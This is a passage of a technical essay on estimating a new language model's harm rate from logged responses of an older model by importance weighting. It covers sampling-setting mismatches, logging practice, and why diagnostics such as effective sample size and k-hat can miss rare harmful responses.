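Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, calculated weights for whole responses with a lag of 10 updates, using Qwen2.5-7B. As training continued, the effective sample size collapsed, and then accuracy fell sharply. A smaller model with a lag of 12 updates showed the same pattern. Capping the weights at 8 delayed the collapse longer than the other caps and filters they tried, but did not prevent it.

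*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) describes a test with two copies of Qwen3-1.7B. One copy generated text with its original parameters while the other was trained. The effective sample size fell below half the number of observations at update 11. If $\ln w$ had been normally distributed, this would have happened three updates later, so the weights had a heavier tail than under the normal distribution used for the table above.

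These experiments used particular tasks and learning rates, so a lag of 10 updates doesn't correspond to a fixed divergence. Training also has remedies that evaluation lacks. Huang and colleagues made each update smaller when the effective sample size fell, and training then remained stable with a lag of at least 128 updates. Li and colleagues copied the learner's current parameters to the copy that writes responses whenever the effective sample size fell below half. A developer estimating a harm rate has no update to shrink, and updating the writing copy would mean generating responses from the candidate, as replay does.

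### How serving settings remove overlap

The settings a company uses to serve a model can remove overlap even if the two models are similar. The clearest case is top-p sampling, which chooses each token only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, for example 0.95.

Suppose the tokens that the old model's setting excludes carry a share $\varepsilon$ of the candidate's probability at each step. The share of the candidate's $T$-token responses that could not have entered the log is then

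$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1% and responses are 500 tokens long, this share is 39%. It falls to 5% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01%, and rises to 86% if $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.1% but responses are 2,000 tokens long. The share is part of the missing mass, so in the first case a developer who adds the missing mass as a margin would have an upper limit on the harm rate of at least 39%, however large the log.

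The loss is smaller if the candidate also uses top-p sampling, because the loss then comes only from tokens that the candidate keeps and the old model excludes. But a single such token makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence infinite, which is one reason the Qwen Pilot Team used a different measure.

Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token, has a similar effect. A low temperature makes unlikely tokens even rarer. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the log can contain only one response to each context.

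Top-p sampling also changes the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. If these tokens hold 99% of the original probability, the software divides each one's probability by 0.99 so that they add up to one. If a developer uses the old model's original probabilities instead, each ratio is about 1% too high, and the weight of a 500-token response is about 150 times too high. Using the candidate's original probabilities as well cancels the error only if both models' kept tokens hold the same share at each step.

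In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems when they compared probabilities from two programs. Their model's recommended settings were a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, but for the comparison they set the temperature to 1 and switched off top-p sampling. A company can't change these settings for conversations it has already logged.

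### Errors in the probabilities

Many logs don't include the old model's probabilities. A developer who still has that model can recover them by running it on the logged text. Otherwise the developer must fit a second model to imitate the old one, and *OTROPE* notes that the fitted model may be wrong.

Small errors matter because they accumulate over the response. If every log-probability is off by 0.001 in the same direction, the weight of a 500-token response is off by a factor of 1.65. Random errors partly cancel, but they still spread the weights out. At that length, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 per token would cause a loss about as large as the one in Landesberg and Narayan's test with a cloned model.

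Such errors can arise even when the developer has the right model. Companies usually serve a model with one program and train it with another. The two programs do the same calculation in a different order and round the results differently. Serving software also generates tokens one at a time, while training software processes a whole response at once.

Qi and colleagues measured the effect by generating 32 responses to each of a set of mathematics problems, then recalculating the responses' probabilities in the training software with the same model parameters. With BF16, the number format that most developers use for training, the gap between the generation software's probability for a whole response and the training software's grew with the response's length. The gap was about 24 times smaller with FP16, which also takes 16 bits but stores numbers more precisely.

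The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express the disagreement about a token as $\varepsilon_t$, the difference between the log-odds that the two programs give it. If $p_t$ is the probability in the training software, the ratio of the two probabilities is

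$$k_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}$$

Even a sizeable disagreement barely changes the ratio when $p_t$ is close to one, but the ratio can become very large when $p_t$ is small. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ averaged about 7, but its square averaged about 9.2 million. In an ordinary model, the disagreements stayed close to zero.

### Truncated weights as a correction in training

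Reinforcement learning researchers adopted truncated weights in 2025 and 2026 to deal with differences between the training and serving software's token probabilities. The training software multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its own probability for that token to the serving software's, with the ratio capped. Yu and colleagues describe importance weighting as the standard remedy, and Huang and colleagues cite two large training systems, LlamaRL and AReaL, that truncate the weights.

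The results are mixed. Qi and colleagues trained a model on problems it could already solve some of the time, so a sound method should have reached nearly 100% accuracy. They repeated the test in two training frameworks, with these results:

| Method | Highest training accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, no correction for the mismatch | 73% and 84% | collapsed |
| BF16, truncated weight for each token | 82% and 88% | collapsed |
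| BF16, dropping responses with a weight above 3 | 95% | stable but slow |
| FP16 | 99% | stable |

*Beyond Precision* (2026) likewise found that truncating or dropping large weights sometimes only postponed the collapse. Yu and colleagues got better results with a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident in a token. Their method had the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks on all three models they tested.

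This success is weak evidence that importance weights can estimate harm rates. A weight for one token corrects the probability of that token given the text before it, but not the probability of the earlier text itself. Training can still progress despite the remaining bias, because it needs only a useful direction for the next update. Estimating a harm rate, however, requires the weight of the whole response.

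The better lesson from this work is to prevent the mismatch. The developer should use the old model's probabilities as the serving software recorded them when it chose each token, and calculate the candidate's probabilities with the software and number format that will serve it after release.

### A health coach with eight choices

Weighting is much easier when a system makes a few discrete choices and the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a system first makes a choice $c$, such as whether to search the web, and a language model then writes the text $a$. If the new system uses the same language model, the probability of the text cancels:

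$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(c \mid x)\,p(a \mid c,x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)\,p(a \mid c,x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)}$$

The length of the response then has no effect on the weight.

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied this idea to a health coach that seven students used over several days. The coach could search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and it could answer concisely or in detail, giving eight combinations. The log had 350 turns, and users rated 280 of them from one to five stars.

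The log did not contain the probabilities of the choices, so Ozolcer and Bae trained classifiers to estimate them. They capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. They used a self-normalised estimate for tool success and engagement, and a doubly robust estimate for user satisfaction.

Of the four policies compared, always using a tool had the highest overall score, 0.304 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.524). Never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). The two policies that used tools selectively scored 0.006 and 0.113.

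The average concealed large differences between users. Always using a tool appeared to help people with high health literacy and low confidence in their own abilities. For people with low health literacy and high confidence, it lowered both the objective score and satisfaction.

The weights were manageable, but the conclusions are tentative. The intervals for always and never using a tool overlap. Both components slightly favoured never using a tool before Ozolcer and Bae weighted them by users' health literacy. The comparison between users divides only seven people into four groups.

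The estimated probabilities add further uncertainty. For the choice of tool, they differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. If the true probability of a choice was 30% and the classifier estimated it at 14%, the weight would be about twice as large as it should be.

A developer could use the same approach to evaluate a new rule for when an assistant searches the web or passes a conversation to a person. It doesn't work for a new language model, because the probabilities of the text no longer cancel in the importance weights.

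### Choosing the model that produces the responses

Weighting whole responses can also work if the developer chooses the model that generates them. Angell and colleagues, for example, sample from a modified version of the candidate model, and their results depend on how they choose that version.

The ideal sampler would produce only the candidate's harmful responses, in the same proportions as the candidate does. Every weight would then equal the harm rate, so the estimate would have no variance. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing which responses are harmful, so Angell and colleagues choose the version with the smallest estimated divergence from it. This divergence, $D_{\text{harm}}$, is the exponent in Chatterjee and Diaconis's result for rare events, so it determines how many responses they need.

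A stronger modification produces more harmful responses but moves the sampler further from the candidate. Angell and colleagues used 10% of their harmful requests to find the best balance. For every model they tested, the version they chose had a lower error than the alternatives.

Most estimates from 1,000 weighted responses per request agreed closely with estimates from 10,000 directly sampled ones. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, and its advantage over direct sampling was greatest when the behaviour was rare.

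The tests covered single replies from fairly small models that don't reason before answering. A long chain of reasoning would add many more factors to each weight. The method also requires access to the new model's parameters, which its developer has but most outside auditors don't.

A developer with an old log can't make this choice, because the old model has already fixed $D_{\text{harm}}$.

### What to log now

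A company that wants to keep weighting possible for future models should record the following for each response:

- The identifier of every token, as well as the text. The same text can correspond to several token sequences, and splitting it again may give a different one.
- The log-probability of each chosen token at the moment of sampling, both before and after temperature and top-p sampling.
- The sampling settings, and the share of probability that top-p sampling kept at each step.
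- The full context, including the system prompt, stored memories and tool results.
- The versions of the model and serving software, and the number format.
- Any discrete choice, such as whether to use a tool, with its probability.
- The rule that decided whether the response entered the log or received a label. If the chance depended on the outcome, the developer needs to know that chance.

The company should store the log-probabilities at high precision. Yu and colleagues stored theirs with a resolution of about 0.005. When they set a cap finer than this, rounding errors triggered it, and average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

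The developer should also keep a working copy of the old model and its serving software to repeat Landesberg and Narayan's check with a cloned model before estimating anything about a candidate.

Logs collected only with top-p sampling can't restore the overlap it removes. To restore it, the company could serve a small, random share of responses without top-p sampling. If that share is 1%, a response that top-p sampling would have excluded can enter the log, but its weight is 100 times what it would be if no responses used top-p sampling. A million records would include only about 10,000 responses sampled this way. A larger share would reduce the weights, but more users would receive the unlikely and sometimes incoherent text that top-p sampling is meant to prevent.

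## What a check computed from the log can detect

Before relying on a weighted estimate, a developer would normally look at the effective sample size and $\hat k$. Both depend only on the responses in the log, so a response that the old model happened not to give can't affect either. In the worked example, this happens in the 37% of logs that contain no harmful response C.

### A log that passes the usual checks

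In such a log, about 9,000 of the 10,000 records have a weight of 0.89 and about 1,000 have a weight of 1.90. The estimated harm rate is zero and the true rate is 1%, yet the effective sample size is about 9,140.

*Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026), which concerns sampling from complicated distributions, explains that a high effective sample size means only that the observed weights are even, and that a region missing from the sample can't lower it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an effective sample size close to the size of the dataset as a sign that the old and new policies cover similar ground, but the example shows that this can be wrong.

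The value of $\hat k$ gives no warning either. The 300 largest weights in this log are all 1.90, so a Pareto curve can't be fitted to them. The weights in a real log would vary a little, but if those of B were spread evenly between 1.8 and 2.0, the fitted tail would end near 2 and $\hat k$ would be close to −1, far below any warning level.

Pareto smoothing uses the moderately large weights to predict the very large ones. This works when the weights run continuously from moderate to very large, but here there are none between 2 and 100. A similar gap could appear if the old model almost always refused some kind of request and the candidate sometimes complies. The weights of long responses vary so much that they might partly fill such a gap. Nobody seems to have measured how common these gaps are in real logs.

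### The average weight

One simple check does react to the missing C. With full overlap and correct probabilities, the raw weights should average one. If $\bar w$ is their average in the log and $s_w$ their standard deviation, the developer calculates

$$z = \frac{\bar w - 1}{s_w/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.990 - 1}{0.304/100} \approx -3.3$$

The average is more than three standard errors too low. If the weights were as even as they look, this would happen in fewer than one log in 1,000.

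The result is significant only because the log contains no large weight. The true standard deviation of the average is about 0.0104, mostly because of C's weight of 100, so a shortfall of 0.0099 is ordinary. But a developer who sees only weights below 2 should expect an average very close to one, and can conclude from the shortfall that something is missing from the log.

Self-normalising hides this evidence. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) notes that the denominator of the self-normalised estimate converges to one if overlap holds and the probabilities are right. Dividing by it makes the weights average exactly one even when those conditions fail. In the log without C, this raises the candidate's share of A from 80% to 80.8% and of B from 19% to 19.2%, which amounts to assuming that the missing 1% of responses are harmless. The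 developer should therefore check the average weight before self-normalising, truncating or smoothing.

The size of the log limits what the check can find. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 95% chance of detecting a missing mass $m$. If the average is roughly normal, this requires

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{3.29\,s_w}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The table applies this to the example and to two of the divergences considered earlier, 0.5 and 2 nats over a whole response.

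| Standard deviation of the weights | Smallest detectable missing mass, 10,000 records | Smallest detectable missing mass, 1 million records | Records needed to detect 35 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (log without C) | 1.0% | 0.10% | about 8 million |
| 1.3 (0.5 nats) | 4.3% | 0.43% | about 150 million |
| 7.3 (2 nats) | 24% | 2.4% | about 4.7 billion |

With 10,000 records, the check finds the missing 1% in about 95% of the logs without C, but it would usually miss a harm a tenth as common.

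A low average can arise because the old model rarely or never gives some of the candidate's responses, or because the calculated probabilities are wrong. Running the same calculation on a clone of the old model helps to distinguish these causes. Even when the probabilities are right, the shortfall measures how much probability is missing, not what share of it is harmful. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, the contribution of behaviour that never appears in the logs can't be identified from them.

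### The average weight in 103 million advertisements

Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, applied this check to 103 million display advertisements from the company Criteo. Each advertisement showed between one and six products. The system chose them one at a time, so multiplying one factor per position gives the advertisement's probability, much as multiplying one factor per token gives a response's probability.

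The researchers used the log to evaluate a policy that picks and orders products completely at random. The existing system could have produced any selection, so overlap was complete and the weights should have averaged one. The table shows four of the six cases, with clicks given per 10,000 advertisements.

| Products shown | Average weight (99% interval) | Random policy, raw estimate | Random policy, self-normalised | Existing system |
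|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 |
| 4 | 0.88 ± 0.39 | 90.3 | 103.0 | 141.1 |
| 5 | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 58.6 | 157.3 | 126.0 |
| 6 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 48.2 | 95.2 | 90.6 |

With five products, nearly two-thirds of the expected weight is missing. The self-normalised estimate then implies that choosing products at random would attract a quarter more clicks than the existing system, which is hard to believe. Lefortier and colleagues warn that self-normalising can fail catastrophically in such cases, and they limited their later comparisons to advertisements with one product. The policies they trained on those advertisements had average weights between 1.004 and 1.010, and every interval included 1.

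In the four-product case, the average weight is 12% too low, but a few very large weights make the interval so wide that it includes 1. A developer who looked only for a statistically significant shortfall would have accepted this log. The intervals also assume that the average is normally distributed, which is doubtful with weights this uneven.

### Judging an estimate by its own variance

The usual way to judge an average is to estimate its variance from the same data. For the raw estimate, the formula is

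$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^2 y_i^2 - \frac{\hat V_{\text{raw}}^2}{n}$$

In a log with no harmful response, every $y_i$ is zero, so $\hat v$ is zero too. The developer would report a harm rate of 0% with a standard error of 0%.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this flaw is general. For any tolerance, there is a log size at which the estimated variance $\hat v$ will probably be below that tolerance, and this size doesn't depend on the two models or on the outcome. But an accurate estimate can require an arbitrarily large log, depending on how different the models are, so a developer who stops when $\hat v$ looks small can stop far too early. The theorem shows a problem in principle but gives no practical limit, since its bound on the log size is about $2 \times 10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1.

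Their example, which reweights fair coin tosses to imitate a biased coin, shows the problem at realistic sample sizes. They estimated the mean of an outcome that always equals one, and the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small from the first record to the millionth, even when the estimate was badly wrong. They could see the error because they knew the right answer was one. The average-weight check also relies on knowing that answer, since the average weight is the raw estimate of this outcome's mean.

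Correcting the sample size doesn't solve the problem, because a standard error of zero remains zero for any sample size. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) does report that confidence intervals contained the true value more often in small logs when an effective sample size replaced the number of records. Cautious versions of the effective sample size worked better than the usual formula.

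Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that any diagnostic will fail if it depends on the accuracy of an importance-weighted estimate. They propose one that doesn't, the largest weight's expected share of the total:

$$q_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right]$$

They suggest treating a log as large enough once $q_n$ falls below a threshold such as 0.01. However, $q_n$ is an average over many simulated logs of the same size, and a developer usually has only one log. They prove that $q_n$ must be small if the estimate has converged, so a large value warns that it has not, but they don't prove in general that a small value means the estimate is good.

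In the log without C, the largest share is $1.9/9{,}900$, or about 0.0002. Averaging over many logs, including those that contain C, gives a $q_n$ of about 0.006, which still passes.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give a more extreme counterexample. Suppose the old model chooses equally among a million responses, and the candidate gives one of them about half the time and divides the rest equally. A log of 10,000 records will almost certainly miss that response. If it does, every observed weight is 0.5, so $q_n$ is tiny and the effective sample size is exactly 10,000. The average weight is 0.5 instead of one, so checking the average would reveal the problem unless the developer has already self-normalised the weights.

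Vehtari and colleagues reply that $\hat k$ already meets the requirement, because it describes the shape of the tail and is not an importance-weighted estimate. They also object that the largest weight's share varies greatly between samples, even large ones. Both points are fair, but avoiding the circularity of the variance estimate doesn't help when a response never appears in the log. They have found that a thick tail hardly ever looks thin, but mainly in Bayesian models and standard distributions, where large gaps between weights are less likely than after a deliberate change to a model's behaviour.

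### When only a few records are harmful

The outcome-specific index $\hat k_h$ is computed from the products of each record's weight and harm label. If the log contains no harmful records, as can happen when the harm is rare, every product is zero and the index can't be calculated.

If a log of 10,000 records contains 20 harmful ones, most of the 300 values in the usual tail are zeros. The developer could instead fit the curve to the weights of the 20 harmful records, but the fitted tail index would be less precise. Its standard deviation is roughly $(1+k)/\sqrt{M}$, where $k$ is the true index and $M$ is the number of tail values. If $k$ is 0.5, this is about 0.09 with 300 values and 0.34 with 20, so a fit to 20 values could easily give anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The algorithm then pulls the estimate towards 0.5, which narrows this range to 0.3–0.7.

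Whether these values trigger a warning then depends on which sample size the developer uses to set the limit. None of them exceeds the limit of 0.7 for 10,000 records, but all of them exceed the limit of 0.23 for 20 records. The stricter limit is more sensible, because even with equal weights, 20 harmful records leave a standard deviation of about 22% of the rate. But the developer can work that out from the number of harmful records, without $\hat k_h$. When there are so few, their number and the largest harmful weight's share of the estimate are together more informative than $\hat k_h$.

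### Studies that compared diagnostics with actual errors

Few studies have tested whether these checks predict real errors. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) argues that the average-weight check lacks a precise rule for rejecting an estimate. The paper instead follows Owen's advice to reject an estimate when the effective sample size is below 1% of the log, and tests this rule on simulated policies.

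The procedure tested whether each of 2,000 new policies was better than the old one. With the 1% rule and self-normalised estimates, it accepted none of the worse policies and rejected 10 better ones when the new policies were close to the old one. When they were close to the best possible policy, and so further from the old one, it accepted 6 worse policies and rejected 1 better one. In that harder case, a significance test alone accepted too many bad policies, and the rule helped to reject them. Setting the cut-off too high also rejected good policies.

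This is encouraging for ordinary rewards, which every record helps to estimate. But the rule does not protect against a rare harm, because the log without C in the worked example has an effective sample size of 91%.

Landesberg and Narayan provide the main test on language models. They calculated diagnostics for the raw weights. They then replaced each weight with a more stable one that depends only on the judge's score, and rescaled the new weights to average 1. The table converts their measure of tail heaviness to the index $k$.

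| Candidate | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Tail index, raw | Tail index, stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the old model | 26% | 99% | 0.9 | below 0.1 |
| Same model, different prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 1.8 | below 0.1 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 3.1 | below 0.1 |
| Deliberately unhelpful model | 0.4% | 85% | 7.7 | below 0.1 |

Both diagnostics clearly showed a problem when calculated on the raw weights, and the estimates based on those weights were poor. After stabilisation, both diagnostics looked excellent, but the estimates ranked only 47% of pairs of models correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When the weights are nearly equal, the estimate is close to the log's plain average, whichever candidate the developer is evaluating. At an effective sample size of 95%, it can differ from that average by at most about 0.22 standard deviations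 of the outcome. The diagnostics had improved because the weights no longer contained much information about the candidate, so a developer should calculate the diagnostics on the raw weights.

Landesberg and Narayan propose a different check, which measures how much of the log consists of responses typical of the candidate. They generate responses from the candidate and calculate how improbable each one is under that model, averaged over its tokens. They then set a limit that 90% of these responses fall below, and the check is the share of logged responses that also fall below it. The share was 80% for the clone and between 19% and 49% for the other candidates. They recommend relying on logged data only if the share is at least 70%, a threshold they set for detecting differences of about 0.02 in average quality with 5,000 records.

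This check separated the clone from the rest, but it leaves out the candidate's least typical responses, which may include the harmful ones. In the worked example, A and B make up 99% of the candidate's responses and nearly all of the log, so the check passes whether or not C is present.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* suggests training a classifier to distinguish the old system's behaviour from the candidate's, but this has a similar limitation. In the example, the best possible classifier would be right 55% of the time if given equal numbers of responses from each model, and C would account for only a quarter of a percentage point of that.

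### Checks from outside the log

A developer can also backtest the method on a past release by estimating the new model's harm rate from logs collected before that release. They record the estimate, its margin, $\hat k$ and the average weight, then compare the estimate with the harm rate in the new model's real traffic, using the same grader for both. Repeating this for several releases and kinds of harm shows whether large errors followed warnings and whether estimates that passed the checks were accurate.

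A backtest can expose errors in the stored probabilities, changes in what users ask and a $\hat k$ limit that doesn't suit long responses. The developer should separately score the harms whose rates changed, because estimates that lean towards the old rate look accurate whenever the rate stays the same. OpenAI scores its replay forecasts against production data in this way, but no one appears to have published a similar test of importance weights for language models.

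Most developers have few past releases on which to backtest the method. If its estimates were good for all three of a developer's past releases, it could still fail for up to 63% of releases, at 95% confidence. A backtest also can't reveal a harmful behaviour that is new in the current candidate.

A small randomised trial, which gives the candidate to a random share of users, can reveal such a behaviour. In the worked example, a trial of 300 responses would include at least one C about 95% of the time, which would contradict an estimate of zero. A trial also exposes errors caused by changes in users' requests or by differences between the test software and the real product. However, users receive the harmful responses, and the trial needs many responses if the harm is rare. If none of $n$ responses is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is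 below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless responses.

Replaying a random subsample of the logged contexts through the new model avoids exposing users to its responses. A replay of 300 contexts has the same 95% chance of producing a C. The developer can also calculate each new response's weight before anyone grades it for harm, and a weight of 100 would stand out against the log's maximum of 1.9. Replay can reveal responses missing from the log, but not changes in users' requests, because the contexts are old. It also won't reveal a grader's mistakes unless people check some of the labels. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 trusted labels per candidate, which would probably miss a very rare harm.

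For rare harms, even a modest replay is much more sensitive than the average-weight check. If a harm occurs 35 times in 100,000 responses and never appears in the log, the check needs about 8 million records for a 95% chance of detection, even under the most favourable conditions in the table above. A replay needs about 8,600 responses for the same chance of including at least one case.
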